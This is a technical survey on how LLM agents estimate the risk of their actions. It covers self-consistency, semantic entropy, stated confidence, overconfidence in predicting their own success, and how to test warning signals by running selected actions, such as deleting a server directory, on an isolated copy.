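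### Rare harms that no sample shows

Sampling can miss a harm even when the simulator's probabilities are right. If the simulator correctly gives data loss a 1% chance, the probability that none of 20 simulations shows it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The agent would need about 300 simulations of an action to have a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once, or about 6,000 in total to have that chance for each of 20 candidate actions.

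Conversely, 20 clean simulations in a row are weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, they rule out only harm probabilities above 14%, and this limit applies to the probability of harm in the simulator, which may be lower than the real one.

Search makes the problem worse. Suppose ten candidate actions each have a 10% chance of causing a loss. Any particular action has a 12% chance of getting through 20 simulations without a loss, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 73%. An agent that prefers actions with no simulated losses will often pick one that was just lucky.

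*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car about to change lanes without knowing whether its blind spot is empty. A simulator may generate several futures in which the lane is free, and the car then hits another vehicle.

They propose that the agent query a separate model about the current situation and gather more information if the answer is uncertain. In their experiments, using such a model improved agents' performance in text-based games. But they wrote the model's rules by hand, so the agents received sound probabilities. The result doesn't show that a language model can supply equally good probabilities for a real server.

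### Evidence that consistency marks errors

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which improves a model's answers by having it reason through a problem several times and taking the most common final answer. The logic, as Althoubi (2026) explains in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, is that an uncertain model gives different answers on different attempts, so agreement is evidence that the answer is right. In the original experiments, voting raised accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points.

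Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text. A second model puts two sampled answers in the same group if each implies the other, and the entropy formula given earlier then applies to the groups. Suppose ten simulations of a deletion end in ten differently worded reports. Six mean that no data was lost, three that the search index is gone, and one that a service failed to restart. The semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits, the same as for ten reports that all contradicted one another.

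In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) compared the consistency of agents' actions with the accuracy of their answers. Four language models each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to search for documents and read them. Answers were right 82% to 87% of the time when a model followed at most two different action sequences in its ten runs on a question, and 41% to 65% of the time when it followed four or more.

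Consistency detected wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best measure for each model. The best measure was the number of different action sequences for one model and the entropy of the final answers for the other three.

Agreement between runs improved accuracy more when it was used to filter answers than when it was used to vote on them. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. When an answer was accepted only if all three runs agreed, 87% to 88% of accepted answers were correct for three of the models, 6 to 14 points above a single run. This left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. For the fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, the filter added about 1 point.

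Consistency and correctness are related partly because easy questions produce both. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, consistency still predicted correctness for three models but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the hardest questions, consistency could mislead. Of 61 cases of consistent behaviour on these questions, the automatic marking scored 52 as wrong, although about 30% of those were marking errors.

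Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, argue that counting whole action sequences is too crude, because one extra step makes two runs look different. They compare only the actions an agent takes from the same situation. If five of ten runs start by looking around and the other five walk to the counter, 20 of the 45 pairs of runs agree, so consistency at that point is 0.44. Averaged over three models and three task types, this measure predicted success with an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.632 for counting sequences as Mehta did.

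The weakest results came from a simulated online shop, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.72. The agents failed some tasks there in every run, even though they behaved very consistently. Ma and colleagues suggest that successful and failed purchases follow the same routine of searching, clicking and buying.

Both studies measured whether an agent's actions or answers were consistent, and neither simulated an action's consequences. They also needed about ten complete runs of each task, which an agent can't carry out when the first run might delete the data. The agent could still sample ten proposals for its next action without executing any and check whether they match. But if all ten were to delete "index_cache", their agreement wouldn't show whether the deletion was safe.

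### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, distinguished two kinds of error in question answering. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and drew 15 more answers at random. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the error self-consistent. They called all other errors inconsistent. They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

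Semantic entropy detected Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistent errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.88, but its self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46. The table gives the range over four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
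| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Small network that reads the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The first row follows almost entirely from the definition of a self-consistent error. An answer that never varies has an entropy of 0, and no correct answer can have less, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 if the detector uses the same samples and grouping as the definition. The few values above 0.5 suggest that the samples or grouping didn't match exactly. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those signals to fail. All of them still did worse on self-consistent errors.

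How well semantic entropy works in practice therefore depends on the mix of errors. AUROC is an average over errors, so if a share f of them is self-consistent, the overall figure is about

0.88(1 − f) + 0.46f.

This is 0.78 when f is 25% and 0.62 when f is 61%. Mehta's agents show a similar tendency. About 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's errors were consistent, and its AUROC was 0.71. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% of errors were consistent, and the AUROC was 0.62.

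Larger models have a less favourable mix of errors, because a greater share are self-consistent. Tan and colleagues compared nine models from two families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. This is the trade-off described earlier for ensembles of stronger simulators.

The last row of the table suggests that adding a different model helps more than drawing more samples. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer in every sample, Llama-3.1-70B also did so on only 9.6%. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters improved error detection for a model with 7 billion. This low overlap is consistent with the high correlations between models reported earlier, since two models can both be wrong without each repeating one wrong answer 16 times. The detector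 read the second model's internal state and learned from labelled errors, so the second model contributed more than a vote.

### How reasoning changes agreement

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi tested how this affects agreement among a model's repeated answers, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights. Each model answered every problem eight times, across three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

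The main measure was the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If n of the samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose three of eight samples give the right answer, 12. If the five wrong answers are 15, 15, 15, 15 and 9, then C = (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and 15 wins the vote by four to three. If the five wrong answers are all different, C is 0 and the right answer wins by three to one. The model is right equally often in both cases, but voting gives the right answer only in the second, where the errors are scattered.

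The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. Reasoning left fewer problems with errors, which could distort the result. Althoubi therefore repeated the test on problems where the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

Voting nevertheless lost little overall, because reasoning made errors rarer. Fewer than half of the samples were right on 37% of problems with reasoning off, but on only 14% with reasoning on. Voting can produce the right answer on few of these problems, and on the rest at least half of the samples are already right. Across all eight models in the study, voting closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy on the main mathematics set, both for models with reasoning and for those without.

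Agreement also remained a good signal of correctness. For the 8B model on that set, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On the other four sets, it was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without. So reasoning helped the model more than it weakened the signal, but the remaining errors were harder to detect.

These results come from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where several wrong answers are possible. A simulator that reports only "data lost" or "no data lost" has just one possible wrong answer in each case, so the collision index is always 1.

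### Asking a model how confident it is

Stated confidence could in principle reveal rare harms without repeated sampling. A model that gives data loss a 1% chance could report that number once, and the agent would not need 300 simulations to detect the risk. This works only if the reported number tracks the actual probability of data loss.

The form of the question greatly affects how often a model overstates its certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have expressed uncertainty. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could decline to answer, and in 80% when it chose a number on a scale. Agents usually ask for a number because a program can compare it with a threshold.

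Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what stated confidence measures. A model answered a question and then rated its confidence using one of ten labels or a number from 0 to 100. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". If confidence were an estimate of correctness, it should predict the later decision only about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right.

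In four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted the decision considerably better than it separated right from wrong answers. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was between 0.51 and 0.68. Its AUROC for the decision was typically higher by 0.13 with labels and by 0.20 with numbers. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 and predicted the decision about equally well. One model gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one test, so an agent could barely use those scores to rank the answers.

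A simpler explanation is that the model decides by checking whether its confidence is high enough. Confidence would then predict the decision well even if it were simply an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the decision but predicted correctness at close to chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. The gap between predicting decisions and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models.

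Landesberg seemed to find the opposite, since a language-model judge's stated probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than its token probabilities were. But Landesberg measured calibration, which is whether answers given 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. Kumaran measured ranking, which is whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that always states its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

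Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before answering. Althoubi combined six signals to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. A high probability for the answer's tokens raised the predicted chance of correctness with reasoning off but lowered it with reasoning on. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, the preceding text has largely determined it, so the probability may show only how strongly that text points to the answer.

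Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident answers more weight when voting, on eight models and five sets of problems. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Weighting changed the winner in only 1.5% of cases, and in those cases the new winner was right 56% of the time.

### Agents that predict their own success

An agent needs to forecast whether an action will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each of three models, one copy wrote the code and another estimated the probability that it would work. The second copy could read files but not run the code. It made its estimate before the attempt, during it, or after seeing the finished code.

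| Model | Actual success | Average prediction afterwards | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC afterwards | AUROC afterwards, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates barely separated working code from broken code. The estimates seemed to separate them slightly less well after the models saw the finished code, perhaps because a plausible solution is reassuring, but with 100 tasks these differences could be chance. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually became less confident during an attempt, but by similar amounts whether it succeeded or failed, so the drop was little use as a warning.

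Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on working code and 12 points on broken code. Subtracting a constant from every estimate would give the same benefit, and a standard statistical correction calibrated this model's original estimates far better than the bug search did. But neither method helps an agent find the broken code. The other two models' estimates fell more on broken code, which would help an agent distinguish it from working code if the result holds up in a larger test.

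The same study measured agreement among the three models. Before any code existed, all three predicted the same result on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were correct, so they were unanimously wrong on about 76% of tasks. When they reviewed finished code for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases, so they were unanimously wrong on about 27%. The two conditions differ in both the instructions and the information available, but the comparison shows that the wording of a prompt can produce a consensus that has little to do with the facts.

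In Mehta's comparison, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.55, against 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency on the same questions. Stated confidence was more useful in the newer models tested by Ma and colleagues, with an average AUROC of 0.77. The AUROC was 0.83 to 0.89 on household tasks but only 0.63 to 0.67 in the online shop. One possible reason is that an agent judging a finished household task can often see whether the object is in the right place. An agent making a forecast before it acts can't check this.

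Training on real outcomes can improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state at every step the probability that its current attempt would succeed. If c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for the estimate is

1 − (c − Y)².

The best strategy is to state the true probability. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

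Training raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 on recorded attempts at three types of task. Much of this increase came from simple cues. A predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86 and beat the trained confidence on two of the three tasks. With those cues removed, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63–0.81, while the untrained confidence was near chance.

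Hathidara then trained agents on tasks they were carrying out, and found that they had mostly learned which tasks they would fail. The agents still found it harder to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. A pre-action check has to make that distinction, because its candidates are all responses to the same situation. Training also required many recorded failures, which an agent on a live server must not produce.

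### How doubt disappears between steps

An agent often splits its work into steps and passes the result of each to the next. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that these results, such as search queries or commands, usually include the agent's decision but not how uncertain it was. They call this confidence laundering because an uncertain guess looks like an established fact at the next step.

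Suppose the first step on the server inspects the directory names and gives a 70% probability that "index_cache" is unused. It passes on the note "index_cache: unused". The simulator, working from that note, gives the deletion a 99% chance of being safe. If the directory is in use, the chance is 5%, so the estimate should have been

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.71.

Sampling the simulator 20 times won't recover the missing uncertainty, because every sample starts from the same note. Repeating the whole process from the first step could recover it, since about six of the 20 runs would then describe the directory as in use. Mehta's results suggest that early steps matter in this way. For Llama 3.1 70B, the runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, and Mehta attributes many of the consistent errors to an early wrong action that the agent never reversed.

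In experiments with several models, Shi and colleagues found that passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in the next step. They argue that a single number loses too much, because it doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the evidence, the instructions or the choice of tool, and propose passing on part of the model's internal state as well. For the server, a plainer note such as "probably unused, judging only by the name" might be enough to show what the next step should check.

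### Confidence in simulated outcomes

The simulator in *MLE-World* predicts which type of error a machine-learning program will produce, from a list of 82 possibilities that includes no error, before it predicts the program's output. Its confidence is the token probability it gives to the most likely entry, not a confidence stated in words.

On 1,700 programs that the simulator had not seen, its predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time. When the researchers sorted the programs into five groups by confidence, predictions of the error type, the printed output and the program's score were more accurate as confidence rose. Programs that ran out of time were the hardest to predict, because the code alone doesn't show how long a run will take. All 1,700 programs belonged to tasks from the training data, and on three new tasks accuracy was 53.3%.

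The researchers then let an agent skip the real run when confidence was high. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40% and left the quality of the final programs about the same. In a separate test, skipping by confidence used 19% less running time than skipping at random, for similar quality, so confidence helped show which predictions to trust.

One of the agent's search methods favours programs with uncertain predictions. This method, like the planner GTP's optimistic rule, suits only an agent that can tolerate failed attempts.

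### Whether choosing confident actions chooses overconfident ones

The 1,700 test programs were not chosen by a search that used the simulator, so the results may not apply to programs chosen that way. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that confidence checked only on data like the training data can become unreliable once a controller acts on the model's predictions, and recommends rechecking it after every change to the controller.

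A confidence score can do well on the usual test and still fail in this way. Suppose 98% of an agent's candidate actions are perfectly safe, and the model states a confidence of 0.98 for each. The other 2% have a true safety of 0.05, but the model states 0.99 for each. Average confidence is 0.980 and average safety is 0.981. The standard measure of calibration error groups predictions into ten equal ranges of confidence. All these actions fall into the same group, so the measured error is only 0.001.

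If the agent picks the most confident of 20 independent candidates, it always picks a misread action when one is present, which happens in 33% of searches. The average safety of the selected actions is 0.68, although the model's stated confidence in each is at least 0.98.

Whether real models behave like this is mostly untested. The closest evidence comes from *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026), which used a form of chess where each player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. Capturing that piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated a probability for each piece that might hold the role. The game's records later showed which piece held it.

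Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece 62 times after giving it a probability above 50%. It was right in none of the 22 cases in the first set of games and in one of the 40 in a planned repeat. In the first set, giving every remaining enemy piece the same probability would have produced about a seventh of the model's squared error. Four other model configurations showed a weaker form of the same pattern, each with 24 or fewer such captures.

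The result doesn't prove that acting on confidence selects overconfident beliefs. Pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to hold the secret role, so even a sensible forecast would look worse on captured pieces than on the rest. The model is also a poor one to generalize from, because a benchmark that Joshi cites ranked it the worst-calibrated of fifteen. And the model stated beliefs about a hidden fact, without simulating what its move would do.

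The agent in *MLE-World* runs any program that has the best predicted score so far, which is where this kind of selection is strongest. It does so however confident the simulator is, because it needs a real score to decide which program to submit. An agent about to delete a directory could follow the same rule only by first trying the deletion on a copy of the server.

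## How to test a warning signal on the actions a search selects

Trying an action on a copy of the server protects the data and can also show whether the agent's warning signal works. An engineer lets the agent search as it would in normal use, runs the selected actions on the copy, and compares the outcomes with the simulated scores and the signal. This tests the signal on the actions the search selects, which most of the studies described so far did not do.

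### The experiment

1. The engineer collects many situations like those the agent will face, such as nearly full servers. On a separate set of servers, the engineer fixes the level at which the signal counts as a warning.
2. The agent searches each situation with several budgets, such as K = 5, 20 and 80. At each budget it searches once by mean score alone and once with the signal in the objective.
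3. The engineer executes every selected action in the copy, including those the signal flagged, and records what was lost.
4. For each budget and objective, the engineer reports the average overstatement and the harm rate, first for all selected actions and then for those the signal passed as safe.

The test should include flagged actions because blocking an action hides its outcome. Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss this problem for self-driving cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. An engineer working on a copy of a server can instead run the flagged action and then reset the copy. Salako and Muhammad also show that when records don't separate false alarms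 from missed dangers, analysts can dangerously overestimate a system's reliability, even if they try to use the records cautiously.

Afrin and Shihab recommend reusing candidates across budgets, so that the first 20 of the 80 candidates are also the candidates for the K = 20 search. Differences between budgets then don't come from drawing a separate set of candidates for each. Reuse also saves executions. If the source proposes candidates independently, the best of the 80 is among the first 20 a quarter of the time, and one execution covers both budgets.

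The main positions predict different results:

| Position | Expected result as K grows |
|---|---|
| Disagreement marks simulator error | Harm stays rare among the actions the signal passes, even with disagreement in the objective |
| Agreement hides shared error | Harm becomes more common among the passed actions, especially with disagreement in the objective |
| Uncertainty is not a measure of danger | Penalizing disagreement about the next state does not reduce harm, but penalizing predicted harm does |

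Testing the last prediction takes one more version of the search, with a harm predictor trained on past outcomes.

Two studies have run parts of this experiment. Wang's navigation test compared collisions with and without the disagreement penalty, but at only one search budget. Afrin and Shihab's test with five judges used several budgets, rules with and without a penalty, and exact answers. Neither study reported harm or error separately for low-disagreement choices. Afrin and Shihab left such a count out of an earlier audit, partly because the count's thresholds came from the test data.

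### Why a correlation over all candidates misleads

Measuring the correlation between signal and harm over recorded cases takes much less computation. Wang recommends this as a check before deployment, rejecting signals with a correlation below 0.3 or an AUROC below 0.65. Disagreement in the navigation task would have failed this check. A signal that passes could still fail on the actions a search selects, because the check covers recorded states in general.

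The language-model judge that Landesberg studied shows how large the difference can be. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Treat each score as the average for its prompt plus the answer's deviation from that average. The overall correlation is then

r = √(B_S B_O) r_between + √(W_S W_O) r_within,

where B and W are the shares of variance between and within prompts, S stands for the judge's scores and O for the reference scores. Landesberg found that 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. The last term is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06. Only an eighth of the overall correlation came from comparing answers to the same prompt, which is the only comparison a search makes.

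The choice of candidates can inflate the result further. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. In the same way, including absurd actions in a server test, such as wiping the whole disk, could make a warning signal look better than it is. In a small pilot of 24 prompts, all the candidate answers came from one model, as an agent's proposals usually do. The overall correlation was 0.70, but choosing answers by the judge's score achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement.

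Part of the problem was that the judge's scores took only about 20 values, so two-thirds of the pairs it had to compare were tied. When it compared two answers directly, ties became rare, and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did not help in a stricter test with four answers per prompt.

Landesberg also tested whether uncertainty could identify the prompts that most needed a reliable label. The gap between the judge's scores was a poor guide. The width of the confidence intervals, or the disagreement between resampled scores, had a correlation of about 0.26 with the benefit of getting a label. Choosing prompts this way captured 26% of the benefit of a perfect choice. These results are indirect evidence because they concern text and a single round of selection.

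### How many executions the test needs

If a share p of selected actions causes harm, the probability that n independent executions all avoid harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence limit on p of about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For an agent, 300 executions without harm rule out harm rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 executions without harm.

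Each harmful outcome raises the number of executions needed for the same 1% limit:

| Harmful outcomes | Executions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The upper limit on the harm rate among actions the signal passes depends on how many of them the engineer executes. If the signal passes 60% of selected actions, 300 searches give 180 passed actions, and if none of them causes harm, that rules out only harm rates above 1.7%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 500 searches for each combination of budget and objective.

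If none of the passed actions turn out to be harmful, that may also mean only that the search rarely selects harmful actions. To learn whether the signal detects harm, the engineer needs to test it on harmful actions. If 2% of 300 selected actions are harmful, the test contains six. Even if the signal flags all six, the data are compatible with a signal that catches only 61% of harmful actions.

All these figures assume independent trials. Suppose the 300 executions are ten on each of 30 servers, and the ten on one server always succeed or fail together. They then count as only 30 trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may be correlated, a perfect record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. A perfect record can be evidence of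 strong correlation as well as of reliability.

### Why a stronger search needs new trials

A larger budget makes the search more likely to find a rare action that all the simulators overrate. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is such an action, and the search selects it whenever it is proposed. Then 300 trials with K = 20 proposals each have a 55% chance of never including it, but at K = 2,000 the agent would select it in 18% of searches. An engineer who saw no failures at K = 20 would therefore badly underestimate the risk of raising the budget to K = 2,000.

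A weaker limit carries over to a larger budget if the agent picks the best of K independent proposals from the same source. If a share u of proposals score lower than a given action, then, ignoring ties, raising the budget from K to K′ multiplies that action's chance of selection by (K′/K)u^(K′−K), which is at most K′/K. A harm rate of at most 1% at K = 20 therefore implies at most 4% at K = 80. The test gives no limit for a smaller budget, because a smaller search selects low-scoring actions more often. It also gives none for a policy trained against the simulators or a planner that adapts its proposals to earlier scores, since both change where the proposals come from.

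Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, so test cases must be representative of actual use. They also warn that repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure. Retraining the simulators or changing the warning threshold after a harmful outcome is such a repair, so the count of clean executions should restart from zero.

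Starting the test again after each change makes it more likely that an agent will pass by luck. An agent with a true harm rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without causing harm. If an engineer makes ten changes that leave that rate the same and tests each new version with 300 trials, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%.

### What errors in the anchor do

When no faithful copy exists, the engineer has to measure true safety in some other way, such as with a reviewer or a separate model. Some anchor is necessary because the simulators' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, but the anchor may be wrong too. Suppose it reports q(a) + η(a), where η is its own error. The measured error of simulator j is then

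s_j − (q + η) = e_j − η.

The same η appears in every simulator's measured error, so it looks exactly like a shared error and doesn't change the disagreement between simulators. If η has variance τ² and is independent of the simulators' errors, the measured variance of the mean's error is Var(ē) + τ².

Afrin and Shihab show that a second anchor can remove this distortion. If the anchors' errors η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of the simulators' errors, then

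Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē).

They checked this with artificial errors whose true variance was 0.625. As the noise variance rose from 0.25 to 1, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.87 to 1.63, while the estimate from two anchors stayed at 0.62.

Noise in a single anchor makes the simulators look less accurate than they are, but an anchor that repeats their mistake is more dangerous because it makes them look more accurate. In the earlier example of four simulators with a correlation of 0.65, the true variance of the mean's error is 0.74. If both anchors make exactly the simulators' shared error, the two-anchor estimate of that variance is only 0.09. Even a correct estimate is an average over actions, so it doesn't identify the actions for which the simulators are wrong.

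### An attempt at a certificate

Afrin and Shihab turned the two-anchor method into a certificate, an upper limit on the selected candidate's error that holds with a stated probability. This error excludes any constant shared by all candidates in one situation. For each of m problems, the method draws two candidates and calculates the difference between their measured errors, once with each anchor. It estimates the error variance as half the product of the two differences, averaged over the problems. It then adds a margin for the limited sample and uses a formula to convert the result into a limit for the best of K candidates.

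They tried it with the same mathematics problems and five judges as in their test of 32 answers per problem. One anchor was an exact check of the final answer, and the other was a reward model that was not among the judges. With 80 pairs of answers, the margin was

4√(log 40 / 160) ≈ 0.61,

while the median estimate of the variance was only 0.017. In all 855 combinations of judges, scoring rule and search budget, the certified limit was simply the largest error the method allowed for. The certificate was valid but said nothing useful. Afrin and Shihab calculate that shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

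Even that many pairs would not have given a useful limit for a search over 32 answers. The method allows for errors of up to 2, and a variance of 0.017 is compatible with an error that large in 0.4% of answers. At that rate, about 13% of searches would have at least one such error among their candidates, so a certificate with a 2.5% chance of failure in the search can't rule out such an error. Executing selected actions directly is more efficient when it is possible, since 80 executions without harm would limit the harm rate to 3.7%.

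Because one anchor was exact, the attempt also left open whether two imperfect anchors work on real data.

### When two anchors can be independent

Afrin and Shihab consider independence most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact check and a learned judge. Using models from different families is not enough. The scores of two such reward models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If two anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to true quality, the covariance of their scores equals the variance of true quality, which can't be negative. The negative correlation therefore suggests that this assumption failed on the open-ended prompts. The assumption may also have failed on the mathematics problems, because shared errors can produce a positive correlation.

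Using a different type of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with models that return only probabilities over a fixed set of answers. On criteria with ordered grades, the two types agreed more with each other than with human labels. Sending uncertain cases from one type to the other improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, because the two types mostly made errors on the same cases.

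### The full disk, tested in a copy

In the original server example, the engineer restores the whole disk on an isolated machine, starts the same services and replays ordinary search requests. The agent again selects the deletion of "index_cache", and the simulators' predictions agree so closely that any reasonable threshold would classify it as safe.

The engineer then runs the deletion in the copy. Search requests start to fail, and the attempt to restore the data from the last backup has a 95% chance of failing too, so a single run will probably reveal a loss that the four simulators predicted with a probability of only 2%. If it does, the engineer records the deletion as a harmful action that the signal passed. That is enough reason not to run the deletion on the real server, but measuring how often the signal misses harmful actions requires tests on many other servers.

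The test result depends on what the copy contains. Suppose the copying tool skips every directory with "cache" in its name. In the copy, "index_cache" is empty and deleting it does no harm, so the test confirms the simulators' prediction. The misleading name causes the same error in the tool and the simulators. Three hundred clean executions in such copies would put an upper limit on the harm rate only for the copies.

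Deleting something valuable in the copy, such as the customer database, would show whether the test can detect a loss at all, but it wouldn't reveal that "index_cache" is missing. Comparing directory sizes on the copy and the real server would reveal that, without risk, because it only reads information.

A list of the programs that have files open on the real server can serve as a second anchor. The list can also be wrong, for instance if a program opens its files only at night, but that error doesn't depend on how the tool made the copy. If deleting "index_cache" does no harm in the copy but the list shows the search service using it, the engineer knows one of the two is misleading and can investigate before anything is deleted.
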